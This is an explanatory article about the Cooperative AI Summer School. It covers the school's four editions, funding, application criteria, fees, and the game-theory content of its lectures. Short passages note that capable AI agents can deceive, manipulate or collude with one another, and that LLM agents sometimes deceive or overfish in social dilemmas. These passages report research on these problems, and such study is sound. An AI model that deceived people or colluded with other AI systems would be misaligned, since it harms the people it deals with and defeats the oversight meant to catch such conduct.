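# The Cooperative AI Summer School

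## What the school is and how its four editions differ

The Cooperative AI Summer School is a four- or five-day residential school for students and early-career researchers. Participants hear lectures, present their own research and work on projects in teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a UK charity, has run it every summer since 2023, first in London, then in Santa Cruz, California, then in Marlow, west of London, and most recently in Toronto. The smallest edition had 45 participants and the largest had over 65.

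For its first three years the school introduced newcomers to cooperative AI. In 2026 CAIF turned it into an advanced programme for people already in the field, so descriptions from 2025 or earlier are a poor guide for applicants.

### The field in brief

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, and help people cooperate. The basic difficulty, which is much older than AI, is that the parties' interests can partly agree and partly conflict. This is called a mixed-motive setting. For example, when two drivers arrive together at a point where two lanes narrow to one, both want to avoid a crash and neither wants to wait while the other hesitates, but each would like to go first.

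Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the example exact. Suppose a driver gets 2 for going first, 1 for going second, 0 if both wait, and −10 in a collision. If one driver goes and the other waits, the waiting driver would drop from 1 to −10 by pulling out too, and the other would drop from 2 to 0 by stopping. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, and a set of strategies with that property is called an equilibrium. This example has two, one for each driver going first, and the payoffs don't determine which one to choose. (There is also a third, in which both drivers choose at random and occasionally crash.) People settle it with a wave of the hand or a local custom. Two cars running software from different companies may share no custom, so each can act sensibly from its own point of view and still hit the other.

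Researchers study such problems with two main kinds of AI system. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents, such as simulated cars on a simulated road, learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. An LLM agent is a large language model set up to take actions as well as answer questions, for example by haggling with a seller's agent on a customer's behalf. The contests run by the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) give a sense of how attention has shifted. The foundation's *Events* page lists a 2023 contest for multi-agent reinforcement learning on mixed-motive problems and a 2024 contest for language model agents that cooperate in text-based worlds.

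The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) points out on its website that an AI system that understands other agents well can also deceive and manipulate them, and that one able to commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat. CAIF therefore wants to fund "differential progress", meaning research that advances helpful abilities faster than those open to abuse. People in the field use the term "backfire risk" for the chance that work meant to improve cooperation does harm, for instance by helping AI systems collude.

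### Who runs it and who pays

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) began in 2021. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists two charitable aims. The first is to advance education and research for the public benefit, with a focus on cooperative intelligence in AI systems. The second is to protect public safety and health by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI. The school directly serves the first aim, and CAIF treats building the research field as groundwork for the second.

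CAIF had an average of six employees in 2024, and about £1.03 million of the £1.73 million it spent that year went on grants. Besides the school and the grants, it runs an online curriculum, a summer retreat and a PhD fellowship that it launched in autumn 2024.

The school takes open applications and trains people, while the retreat is for senior researchers. The two are easy to confuse because both take place in summer and both met in Santa Cruz in 2024. The retreat lasts about three days, and CAIF invites people to suit that year's aims, which in practice have been to work out research priorities and start collaborations. It drew around 30 people in 2023 and 38 in 2024.

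The Cooperative AI Foundation's main funder is an association in Basel that has had three names. It was the Center for Emerging Risk Research until July 2022, then Polaris Ventures, and later Macroscopic Ventures. Moneyhouse, a Swiss company-data site, lists Polaris Ventures under the register number CHE-455.562.321, and OnlineInfo.ch's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, from June 2026, has the same number. The Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. A year later, the listed commitment is $11.4 million over four years from Macroscopic Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment, since the sums match at about $1.27 to the pound, roughly the exchange rate at the end of 2023.

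The Swiss register lists the funder's purpose as improving the quality of life of future generations, mainly through research on avoiding technological risks. The *Macroscopic Ventures* entry on EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts its grants at around $30 million in 2025 and names cooperative AI as one of its routes to reducing existential risks from conflict. Ruairi Donnelly, president of the funder's board, was a CAIF trustee until 6 June 2025, the day Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, became one. This is not unusual for a charity with one large backer, but it means the school's view of which problems matter is, to a fair extent, also its funder's.

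Participants' fees cover very little of the cost. In 2024 CAIF spent £249,931 on events and received £7,038 in event income. That spending includes the retreat and any other events as well as the school, so the exact cost per participant can't be calculated from it. If it all went to the school and the retreat, CAIF spent about £3,000 on each of the 84 people at the two events, excluding staff time.

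### The four editions

| Year | Dates | Place | People | Advertised purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16–19 July | London | about 50 | A firm grounding in the field |
| 2024 | 19–23 June | Santa Cruz, California | 46 | A firm grounding in the field |
| 2025 | 9–13 July | Marlow, near London | over 65 | A firm grounding, now also for people from sociology and economics |
| 2026 | 3–7 August | Victoria College, Toronto | 45 | An advanced programme for people already in the field |

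The 2024 school ran from Wednesday 19 June to Sunday 23 June, but the Cooperative AI Foundation reuses text on its event pages, so those dates also appear under "Programme Details" on its 2023 page and on *Summer School 2025* and *Summer School 2026*. The correct dates for 2025 and 2026 are in the box near the top of each page, and they match the calls for applications. Shah (2025), in *Cooperative AI Summer School*, gave 9 to 13 July for Marlow, and Fernández (2026), in *Cooperative AI Summer School 2026*, gave 3 to 7 August for Canada. The 2023 page has no such box, but its fee covers hotel nights on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, which fits 16 to 19 July 2023.

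CAIF has published less about who attended. The clearest description is for 2024, when most of the 46 attendees had just started a PhD in a related topic or hoped to start one soon. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) recap mentions students and early-career professionals "from across the world". It also describes the mix CAIF tries to select each year: a core of people with strong computer science and some game theory, joined by researchers from complex systems science and the social sciences, and people who already apply theory in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes the Toronto group only as "early-career researchers and professionals". Neither recap breaks the participants down by country, discipline or career stage, so it is hard to tell how closely any cohort matched the intended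 mix.

### From a grounding to an advanced programme

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) wanted the 2023 school to increase the number of researchers in the field and teach them its fundamentals. CAIF's *Summer School 2024* page describes a programme running from the "foundations" to the "frontiers", and in its accounts for that year CAIF called its schools events for junior researchers "relatively new to the field".

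In 2025, CAIF still promised a firm grounding, but it began asking applicants for a demonstrated interest in cooperative AI and a track record of impressive work for their career stage.

The 2026 page no longer mentions a grounding in the field. CAIF invited people "already actively working in or studying cooperative AI" and promised more practical project work than in earlier years. Applicants had to submit something they had written on cooperative AI or a closely related subject. CAIF directed people with nothing to submit to its online introductory course, and said that those who finished the curriculum with strong engagement might get a direct invitation to apply.

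The 2026 school in Toronto shifted the balance from talks towards projects. CAIF's recap of the 2025 school in Marlow covers ten talks and its recap of 2026 covers seven, and in Toronto the whole second half of the week went to projects, with workshops to support them. Projects were not new, since everyone at Marlow had joined a team project. *Reflections from the Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, by a participant (Chacon-Chamorro, 2025), lists a final hands-on challenge alongside the lectures, one-to-one meetings and poster sessions. The smaller group in Toronto is weaker evidence of a new approach. It had 45 people, far fewer than Marlow, but the 2024 school was almost exactly the same size and was for newcomers.

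It is less certain whether the participants were more advanced. The writing requirement should have had that effect, but CAIF accepted course essays and blog posts as well as papers, so a master's student with one good essay could count as "already studying cooperative AI". A typical 2024 participant, about to begin a PhD, could still have qualified in 2026 with some relevant writing. The new rules exclude able computer scientists who are merely curious about the field.

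CAIF says it added the extra selection stage because its capacity is limited and it wants to use its resources well and maintain the programme's quality. The growth of other introductory material is probably another reason. In 2023 newcomers had few other ways into the subject, but CAIF has since put several years of lectures on YouTube, and the online curriculum, which served as preparation for the school in 2024, can now do much of the introductory teaching at far lower cost. Recordings cannot provide a team to work with or researchers to criticise a plan, and the 2026 format gives more of the week to these. CAIF may also have been rethinking its work more broadly. In its spring 2026 advertisement *Chief Executive Officer*, it wrote that advanced AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its existing activities might need to evolve.

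### A 2027 school and the new leadership

As of 9 September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had not announced a 2027 school on its blog. This is weak evidence about whether there will be one, because CAIF publicised the 2025 and 2026 schools through event pages and mailing lists, not the blog. September may also be too early for an announcement, since Shah's call for the 2025 school went out only in mid-January of that year.

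A change in CAIF's leadership bears more directly on the school's future. From late 2023, managing director David Norman and research director Lewis Hammond led CAIF jointly. In September 2026, Fernández Ashman (2026) reported in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would become its first chief executive in October. Goebelbecker had spent two years working on strategy and delivery at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Hammond remains research director, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who became chair in May 2025, still heads the board. CAIF wanted a chief executive who would set a new direction for the whole organisation, so the school's 2026 format may not last.

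The other is money. The funder made payments under its four-year commitment in both 2023 and 2024, so the commitment should end in 2026 at the latest unless Macroscopic Ventures has renewed it. CAIF held £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024, more than it spent that year, and the chief executive's duties include finding a wider range of funders.

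## How to get a place and what it costs

As of 5 December 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had no call for a 2027 school on its home page, so anyone preparing for one has to rely on the 2026 rules and what CAIF wanted in earlier years. If CAIF follows its past schedule, the application window will fall early in the year. Shah sent out the call for the Marlow school in mid-January 2025, with a deadline of 7 March, and the first application stage for Toronto closed on 22 March 2026.

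### The expression of interest

Until 2025 people applied in one step. For 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) added a short expression of interest before the full application. CAIF also required one piece of writing on cooperative AI or a closely related topic, which the applicant had to have written in the last two years as main author or a significant co-author. CAIF's communications officer, Fernández (2026), wrote in *[Last Week to Apply] Cooperative AI Summer School 2026* that the expression of interest "should only take a few minutes", which is true only for applicants who already have such a piece.

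CAIF wanted to see the applicant's own thinking, and it accepted papers, thesis chapters, research proposals, technical reports, policy briefs, forum posts and summary documents for a codebase. It valued a thoughtful blog post as highly as a published paper.

A good candidate could still fail at this stage. A thesis from three years ago was too old. A paper with a dozen authors might not count if the applicant had only run one of its experiments, and a strong paper on image recognition would be off topic. CAIF also refused to consider writing that appeared to be mainly AI-generated. It has not explained how it judges this, and judging by appearance can both miss AI-generated text and reject human writing. The wording seems to allow applicants to use a language model to correct their English. Applicants whose own writing is bland and general run some risk of rejection, so a piece with a definite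 argument or some original data is safer.

CAIF promised to reply to everyone with an invitation to complete the full application, a rejection, or, "in exceptional cases", an immediate offer of a place.

### What CAIF looks for

For the first school, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) expected applicants to have a basic grounding in AI and the mathematics behind it. If too many people applied, it would favour those with the strongest evidence of interest in cooperative AI, those already in graduate study or a relevant job, and those from underrepresented backgrounds. Other things being equal, it would also favour people who had been unable to attend a past school or might be unable to attend a future one. The mention of past schools can't apply to the first one, so CAIF probably edited this text for 2024.

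Five criteria then replaced these priorities:

- potential for impact
- motivation and engagement with cooperative AI
- timing and career stage fit
- prioritisation of challenges in cooperative AI
- contribution to the summer school group

They appear on the event pages for both 2024 and 2025, next to a remark that applications had far exceeded places "for the past two years". Only one school had taken place before the 2024 edition, so CAIF probably wrote the list for 2025 and copied it to the 2024 page.

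In the Cooperative AI Foundation's application form, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2024*, applicants gave their degree subject and university, attached a CV, and wrote two answers of up to 200 words each, one on why they wanted to learn more about cooperative AI and one on which challenges they thought were most important for the field to solve. The foundation also asked whether they belonged to a group underrepresented in AI, whether they wanted a fee waiver, and whether it could keep their details for up to seven years in a database of people in the field. It did not ask for references, transcripts or a writing sample.

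CAIF has not published definitions of the five criteria, but their names and CAIF's other statements give a fair idea of what it looks for under each.

Judging potential for impact probably means guessing what a candidate will go on to do. For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it particularly valued "impact-driven" candidates. It judged their past work relative to their career stage, so a master's student did not have to match a postdoc's publications. A candidate with excellent papers but no idea what difference they might make would look weak on this criterion.

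For motivation and engagement, evidence of effort should count for more than enthusiasm. Applicants can show effort by having read some of the research, taken a course or started a small project. A paragraph about the importance of AI adds little because almost every applicant could write one.

The meaning of career stage fit is less clear. CAIF probably wants people whose next career decision the week could still change. That would explain why most of the 2024 group had just begun a PhD or hoped to begin one soon, and so would still be choosing a topic. Someone about to submit a thesis and start an unrelated job would gain less. Established academics are not excluded, since CAIF has set a fee for faculty every year.

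The criterion on prioritising challenges applies to the second 200-word answer, which has room to argue for one problem, perhaps two. An applicant who lists collusion, deception, bargaining and trust without ranking them has not answered the question. A good answer would also address backfire risk. For example, an applicant who wants to make AI agents better negotiators should recognise that such agents can also get more out of people who negotiate badly.

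An applicant's contribution to the group depends on who else applies. The Cooperative AI Foundation tries to assemble a mix of disciplines, so if many good applicants work in multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of them may lose out to a sociologist with fewer publications. A refusal for this reason is not much evidence of a weak application. Participants also present posters and work in teams, so having their own work to show should help applicants.

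CAIF did not list the five criteria for 2026 or publish the questions in the full application. The writing sample gives it better evidence of engagement and judgement than two short answers could, but nothing suggests it has dropped the other three criteria. Applicants must also be over 18, and CAIF gives priority to those who can stay for the whole programme. It does not award academic credit, but it issues a digital certificate that a university may choose to accept for credit.

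### The online course

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) directs people who have not written on the subject to its online course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. The course runs for eight weeks and takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, or about 40 hours in total, including a weekly 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. It has eight topics, starting with an overview of the field and the game theory behind mixed-motive settings. It then covers systems in which many agents interact, what makes an individual agent cooperative, the infrastructure that supports cooperation, and how AI can help people work together. The last two topics, backfire risk and how to choose between research problems, are good preparation for the question about the field's most important challenges.

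CAIF expects little prior knowledge, though participants need some experience in beneficial AI and should be comfortable reading academic papers. Past participants include a freelance journalist and a PhD student in economics. People can also read the curriculum on their own. The first unit, CAIF's *What is Cooperative AI?*, has an hour and 35 minutes of required content. An earlier version of CAIF's curriculum, titled *Introduction to Cooperative AI* on the AI Safety Fundamentals site, has optional background sessions on game theory, on machine learning, and on AI safety, ethics and governance.

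The course can also be a way into the school. In 2026, strong participants could email CAIF about a direct invitation, which would presumably let them skip the expression of interest, but they would still have to compete for a place. Joining the discussion groups is probably a better route than reading the units alone, since CAIF has no obvious way of knowing how carefully someone read them. Participants could also turn their coursework into an essay or blog post, which would meet the writing requirement.

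The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August. It began more than three months after the deadline for Toronto and overlapped with the school, so it could only help people applying for a later year.

### The chances of getting in

CAIF has not published the number of applications or the acceptance rate for any edition of the school, saying only that it received many more applications than it had places. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) lists 150 applications for the 16 places on CAIF's PhD fellowship but gives no figure for the school.

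The fellowship is a poor guide to the school's acceptance rate, because it offers years of support, with full funding in half the cases, and has far fewer places. But CAIF judged only 30% of the fellowship applications, about 45 for 16 places, to be relevant and of high quality. If the share is similar at the school, a careful application on the right subject has a much better chance than the overall acceptance rate suggests.

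### Fees and dates

| Year | Students and independent researchers | Faculty and other professionals | Hotel | Deadline | Decision by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £249 | £499 | 3 nights | 7 May | 15 May |
| 2024 | $350 | $700 | 4 nights | 26 April | 10 May |
| 2025 | £250 | £500 | 4 nights | 7 March | 10 April |
| 2026 | £275 | £550 | Whole school | 22 March (first stage) | No date published |

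The price has barely changed. At about $1.27 to the pound, the 2024 student fee was roughly £275, the same as in 2026. Every year the fee has covered a hotel room, dinner on the first night, and all breakfasts and lunches. Participants pay for their own travel, any visa and the remaining dinners. A flight from another continent will usually cost more than the fee.

For 2024 and 2025, CAIF refunded half the fee to people who cancelled at least 30 days ahead and nothing to those who cancelled later. It might refund the full fee, however, if it could fill the place. CAIF gave no refund terms on its 2026 page.

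### Waivers, bursaries and visas

CAIF offers a fee waiver to people whose institution or employer can't pay, and asks for a supporting letter from an academic supervisor or someone equivalent. An independent researcher with no supervisor should think early about who could write it.

A waiver covers only the fee. In 2023 and 2024, CAIF invited people to get in touch if they also needed help with costs such as flights. Since 2025 it has offered bursaries for travel, visas and food to people who could not otherwise attend. It sends the details only to successful applicants and has not published the number or size of the bursaries. People who depend on one therefore have to apply without knowing whether they will be able to go.

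Visa rules depend on the host country. For Santa Cruz, the Cooperative AI Foundation told citizens of eligible countries to get an online travel authorisation, then $21, and everyone else to apply for a US visa. For Marlow, those who needed a visa would most likely apply for a Standard Visitor Visa, at about £100. Both times, CAIF advised travelling on a passport valid for at least six months. For Toronto, it promised invitation letters but gave no further guidance.

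For applicants who need a visa, the time between acceptance and the school matters as much as the fee. In 2024 successful applicants could hear as late as 10 May for a school that began on 19 June, which left less than six weeks to get a US visa. In 2025 CAIF allowed three months and said this was to leave time for visa applications. Under the refund rules of those years, someone refused a visa late could also lose the whole fee. CAIF wrote in its 2024 accounts that it alternates the school between the US and Europe. Toronto was a slight exception, but the school has still switched between North America and Europe every year, so Europe is the best guess for 2027.

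### How much of the cost participants pay

The Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF's) accounts suggest that fee waivers are common. They show £7,038 of event income in 2024. Even if all of it came from school fees, it would cover only about 25 of the 46 participants at the student rate. At least 20 people therefore paid nothing, unless CAIF recorded some fees elsewhere in its accounts. The number of free places would be higher if anyone paid the professional rate.

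Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's £21,393 in event income for 2023 almost certainly came from a source other than fees. About 50 people attended that year's school, and 50 student fees would have brought in only £12,450. To reach the full amount from fees alone, about 36 of the 50 would have had to pay the professional rate, with no waivers, which is hard to believe of a school for early-career researchers. The foundation also labels this income "event funding", not fees. If the 2024 total also includes other money, fewer than 25 people paid that year.

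If the school cost the same per person as the retreat, it cost about £3,000 a head in 2024, and a student who paid in full covered less than a tenth of that. The retreat may well have been more expensive, but even if the school cost only £1,500 a head, the student fee covered less than a fifth.

The same calculation gives a much lower figure for 2023, when CAIF spent £148,313 on events, or about £1,400 for each of the roughly 105 people at the school, the retreat and a workshop on AI for institutions. The higher figure for 2024 may reflect Californian prices or more help with travel. CAIF also ran a research contest in both years, which may account for part of the spending. Neither total includes staff costs, which were £381,545 across all of CAIF's work in 2024.

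## What the lectures teach

With the lecture recordings, people can sample the teaching before they decide whether to apply.

| School | Lecturers |
|---|---|
| 2024, announced | Noam Brown (OpenAI), Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Fei Fang (Carnegie Mellon), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Joseph Halpern (Cornell), Edward Hughes (Google DeepMind), Nisarg Shah (Toronto) |
| 2024, recorded | Brown, Dennis, Fang, Hadfield, Hughes, Nisarg Shah, Rachel Freedman (UC Berkeley), Lewis Hammond (CAIF) |
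| 2025 | Zarinah Agnew (Collective Intelligence Project), Nora Ammann (ARIA, a UK research agency), Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon and Oxford), Hammond (CAIF), Kate Larson (Waterloo and Google DeepMind), Ariel Procaccia (Harvard), Christian Schroeder de Witt (Oxford), Audrey Tang (Taiwan's cyber ambassador), Cecilia Tilli (CAIF), Eugene Vinitsky (New York University), Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
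| 2026 | Hammond (CAIF), Zhijing Jin (Toronto), Noam Kolt (Hebrew University), Marc Lanctot (Google DeepMind), Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood Research), Nisarg Shah (Toronto), Tan Zhi-Xuan (National University of Singapore) |

For 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed speakers mainly from game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, among them Conitzer, Brown, Hughes, Nisarg Shah and Jakob Foerster of Oxford.

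The 2024 school has two rows because its event page lists only who was due to speak. Recordings exist for all the announced speakers except, it seems, Halpern. Two more people gave talks. Class Central, a catalogue of online courses, lists Freedman's lecture as *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning*. *8 Prioritisation*, the last unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, includes Hammond's talk on choosing research as required viewing.

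### Coalitions and commitments

Larson's 2025 lecture covered cooperative game theory, which studies self-interested agents working in coalitions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, she discussed when a coalition is stable, meaning no members want to leave and form another, and when its payoffs are fair, meaning they reflect what each agent contributes.

Members of a coalition can have reason to leave even when its earnings are split fairly. Suppose three companies' delivery agents earn 90 by working together, any two of them earn 70, and one alone earns 0. The agents are interchangeable, so 30 each looks fair. The standard measure of an agent's contribution, the Shapley value, is also 30. It averages what the agent adds over every order in which the three could join, which is nothing if it joins first, 70 if second and 20 if last. But any two agents get 60 between them under this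 split, and they could share 70 by leaving together.

No other split solves the problem. For nobody to want to leave, each of the three possible pairs must hold at least 70, or 210 across all three. That sum counts every agent twice, so the agents would need at least 105 in total, and they have only 90. If two of them leave with 35 each, the third has nothing and can offer one of them 40 to switch, keeping 30. The agent now left out can make its own offer, and so on. Meanwhile, the three lose the extra 20 they could earn together. A binding exit charge of 10 per departing pair would be enough to make the equal split stable, because the pair would then have only 60 to share, which is what they already get under that split.

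Conitzer's lecture the same year bears on how AI agents might make such agreements binding. He compared cooperation among people with cooperation among AI agents, and argued that AI systems could have reasons to cooperate that people can't have. He had already expressed worry about what happens without cooperation in *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (2024). His example of algorithms interacting badly was the 2010 "flash crash", when the Dow Jones share index collapsed suddenly for no good fundamental reason.

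The Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* profile lists his laboratory's research directions, which include open-source game theory and the design of an AI system's preferences, beliefs and identity. Open-source game theory studies agents that can read each other's code before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two companies playing this game could each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The two programs would then cooperate, and neither company would gain by submitting a different one, because the other company's program would defect.

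People can't show each other their decision procedures in this way, and it isn't easy for AI companies either. A single different character breaks an exact match, the code of a large language model reveals little about what the model will do, and each company needs proof that the other is actually running the code it has shown.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains that players who can make binding commitments can typically reach any feasible result that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee alone. This also creates a new difficulty, because the players may not agree on which of the many possible agreements to make.

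### Equilibrium selection

Oesterheld's 2026 lecture was about how agents should settle on one of several equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call this problem "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem" in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*. One of the two research directions in the lecture avoids the problem by looking for interventions that improve the outcome whichever equilibrium the agents reach.

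Suppose two companies' agents must choose a common data format. If both choose format A, the first company gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose format B, the payoffs are reversed. If the agents choose differently, both companies get 0. *4 Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, uses almost the same game, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but disagree about whether to hear Bach or Stravinsky.

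Both agents choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its own company's favourite three times out of four. The agents then choose differently five times out of eight, and each company gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get if both agents always chose the other company's favourite.

The companies could agree to toss a coin between A and B, for an average of 2 each. But a company confident of getting its own format expects 3, and will refuse. If both are confident, no compromise looks good to both, even though they can't both be right.

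A safe Pareto improvement gets around this disagreement. The companies let their agents play as before and agree to toss the coin only if the agents fail to match.

| What the agents do | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both choose B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 3, 1 or 1, 3 by coin toss (average 2, 2) |

Neither company can lose by this, whatever it believes about the agents. A company that is sure of getting 3 still gets 3 if it is right. If failure is common, as in the third equilibrium, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 2. Even the loser of the coin toss gets 1 instead of 0.

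For the agents to play as before, they must keep treating failure as worth 0, although it is now worth 2 on average to their owners. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced a version of the idea in which the players jointly tell their representatives to value outcomes differently than the players do themselves. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses the name "renegotiation" for a similar construction, in which programs replace a failed outcome with one that is better for everyone.

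The instruction to the agents is also the weak point. If the agents counted the coin toss as worth 2, holding out for the favourite format would always score higher than giving way. An agent that held out would get 3 instead of 2 if the other gave way, and 2 instead of 1 if the other held out. Both would therefore hold out every time, and the coin would decide every outcome. A company whose agent would otherwise have won 3 would now average 2, so the change would no longer be safe. Each company therefore has a motive to build a tougher agent in secret, and needs a way to check that the other hasn't.

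Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, doubt that such checks are possible when people make the decisions in their own heads. They studied promises that others can verify afterwards from what the players did. In one method, the players commit to a real outcome for each pair of possible announcements, then play a "token game" in which they only announce moves. The token game must have the same strategic structure as the original, so each player's payoffs must be the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In one example, a version of chicken, the new payoffs are half the old ones plus 2.5. Each player's payoff from a crash rises from −9 to −2, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, and the best likely payoff of 5 stays the same. The players can pursue their own interests in the new game, and no outcome is worse for anyone.

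This method fails for the data formats. No outcome improves on 3 and 1 for both companies, so both payoffs must stay the same in the new game. That requires multiplying by 1 and adding nothing, which leaves failure worth 0. In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or sell an outside party a contract tied to the result. Payments between the two companies wouldn't help here, since their payoffs already add up to the maximum of 4 whenever they succeed. Contracts with outsiders work in nearly every game whose total payoff varies, including this one, provided someone will take the other side. In randomly generated games, the new methods produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier ones, and payments helped most.

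Token games rest on the assumption that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is reasonable for ideal players, but LLM agents can respond to the wording of a problem as well as its payoffs, so the assumption needs testing for them. The other research direction in Oesterheld's lecture was to improve how language models reason about questions such as fair bargaining, ethics and equilibrium selection, partly through better datasets and benchmarks. Such benchmarks are probably hard to write because experts don't agree on the right answers.

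### Learning and evaluation

Wellman's 2025 lecture was about testing agents that interact. Each agent's environment includes other agents that adapt, so its score against one fixed set of partners may be a poor predictor of how it will do in use. He proposed meta-game analysis, which treats a whole strategy or trained agent as a single move in a larger game. It builds on empirical game-theoretic analysis, which *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes as using simulator data to estimate a simpler game that standard methods can solve.

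For example, suppose a developer has a soft negotiating agent and a tough one, and simulates every pairing. Two soft agents get 3 each, and two tough agents get 0 each. When a tough agent meets a soft one, the tough agent gets 4 and the soft one gets 1. A test against soft partners would rank the tough agent first, but if everyone adopted it, everyone would get 0. Solving the game with these payoffs gives an equilibrium in which half the agents are tough and half are soft, with an average payoff of 2. The developer learns that the tough agent scores well only when it is rare, and that the population would do better without it, since every agent would then get 3.

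The answer depends on which agents the developer thought to include. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), one of the methods in Lanctot's 2026 lecture, adds new ones automatically. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A policy here is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player one policy to start with, such as acting at random.
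2. Simulate every combination of the players' current policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a game, which gives each player a "meta-strategy", a set of probabilities for using its current policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents who draw their policies from their own meta-strategies.
5. Add the new policies to the table and return to step 2, until training no longer finds a worthwhile improvement.

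Rock, paper, scissors shows why PSRO keeps old policies. If both players start with rock, training produces paper. Paper beats rock, so the solution to the two-policy table is to play paper, and training against paper produces scissors. A learner trained only against its latest opponent would then return to rock and keep cycling. PSRO has all three policies in its table, where the solution is to play each a third of the time, and it stops because no policy does better against that mixture.

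The table's growth is a serious limitation. With ten policies each, two players need 100 simulated combinations and five players need 100,000. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats choosing which policies to add as a central research problem, since a small set should still represent the full game well. Policies can also become too specialised against the current opponents, so the 2017 version gives every existing policy some chance of appearing in training.

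PSRO is most reliable in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive settings, the table can have several equilibria, and the user must decide which one to train against. Users can plug in any rule for solving the table, so PSRO leaves Oesterheld's problem open.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lanctot argued more broadly that researchers should stop modelling other agents as perfectly rational adversaries. He wanted systems that can work out who they are dealing with, how those agents think and how their behaviour changes. He also presented Game of Thoughts, and concluded that safe systems will need to combine learning done in advance with reasoning that adapts during interactions.

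People are a harder case, because a developer can't run millions of simulations with them. Vinitsky's 2025 lecture was about training agents to work with people using little or no human data. Such data is expensive and scarce, and it often misses the rare events that matter most, such as near-collisions on the road. One alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. This was the subject of Brown's 2024 lecture in Class Central's *Self-Play in Artificial Intelligence*. Brown co-created Libratus and Pluribus, the first programs to beat top players at no-limit poker. Unlike a poker agent, a driving agent needs to share other people's habits. Cars that train only with copies of themselves might settle on a rule for merging lanes that works among them but confuses human drivers.

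Jin's 2026 lecture covered LLM agents in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the remaining fish double each month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the stock always recovers fully. An agent that takes 20 is better off this month, but if all five do so, the lake is empty. Jin examined why language models sometimes fail to cooperate, looking at mathematical and causal reasoning, morality, communication and deception. The remedy depends on the cause, since an agent that miscalculates how fast the fish recover needs better arithmetic, while one that calculates correctly and overfishes anyway may need rules or penalties. Jin also discussed ways to test mechanisms that might encourage cooperation.

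In 2025 Tilli drew a related distinction between an agent's capabilities (what it can do) and its dispositions (what it tends to do). Both are top research priorities for CAIF. Hammond's 2026 lecture on setting priorities added detecting and preventing collusion between AI systems, and "agentic inequality", roughly the advantage that people with better AI agents have over people with worse ones. He also asked researchers to consider whether their work could backfire and whether future AI capabilities will make a problem more or less important.

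### Institutions and safety

Several lecturers discussed the rules and institutions around individual agents. Hadfield, CAIF's chair, spoke on norms in 2024, according to Class Central's *Normative Intelligence*. She researches the systems of norms that people and machines follow, such as local customs about which driver goes first.

Kolt spoke in 2026 about legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow the law and using legal principles and methods to guide them. He observed that AI agents are already becoming subjects, users and producers of law in practice. It is an open question why a very capable system would obey the law, since fines and prison work on people and companies but may not work on an AI system.

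Procaccia (2025) and Nisarg Shah (2026) both lectured on using AI to write new proposals for groups that disagree. An ordinary vote offers fixed options, such as a bus lane or parking spaces. A language model that has read residents' comments might suggest a bus lane at rush hour and parking for the rest of the day, which could suit most people on both sides. Nisarg Shah suggested that AI agents with conflicting goals could use the same approach. A group that relies on such a system has to trust it to represent everyone's views fairly, because whoever drafts the options has considerable power over the result.

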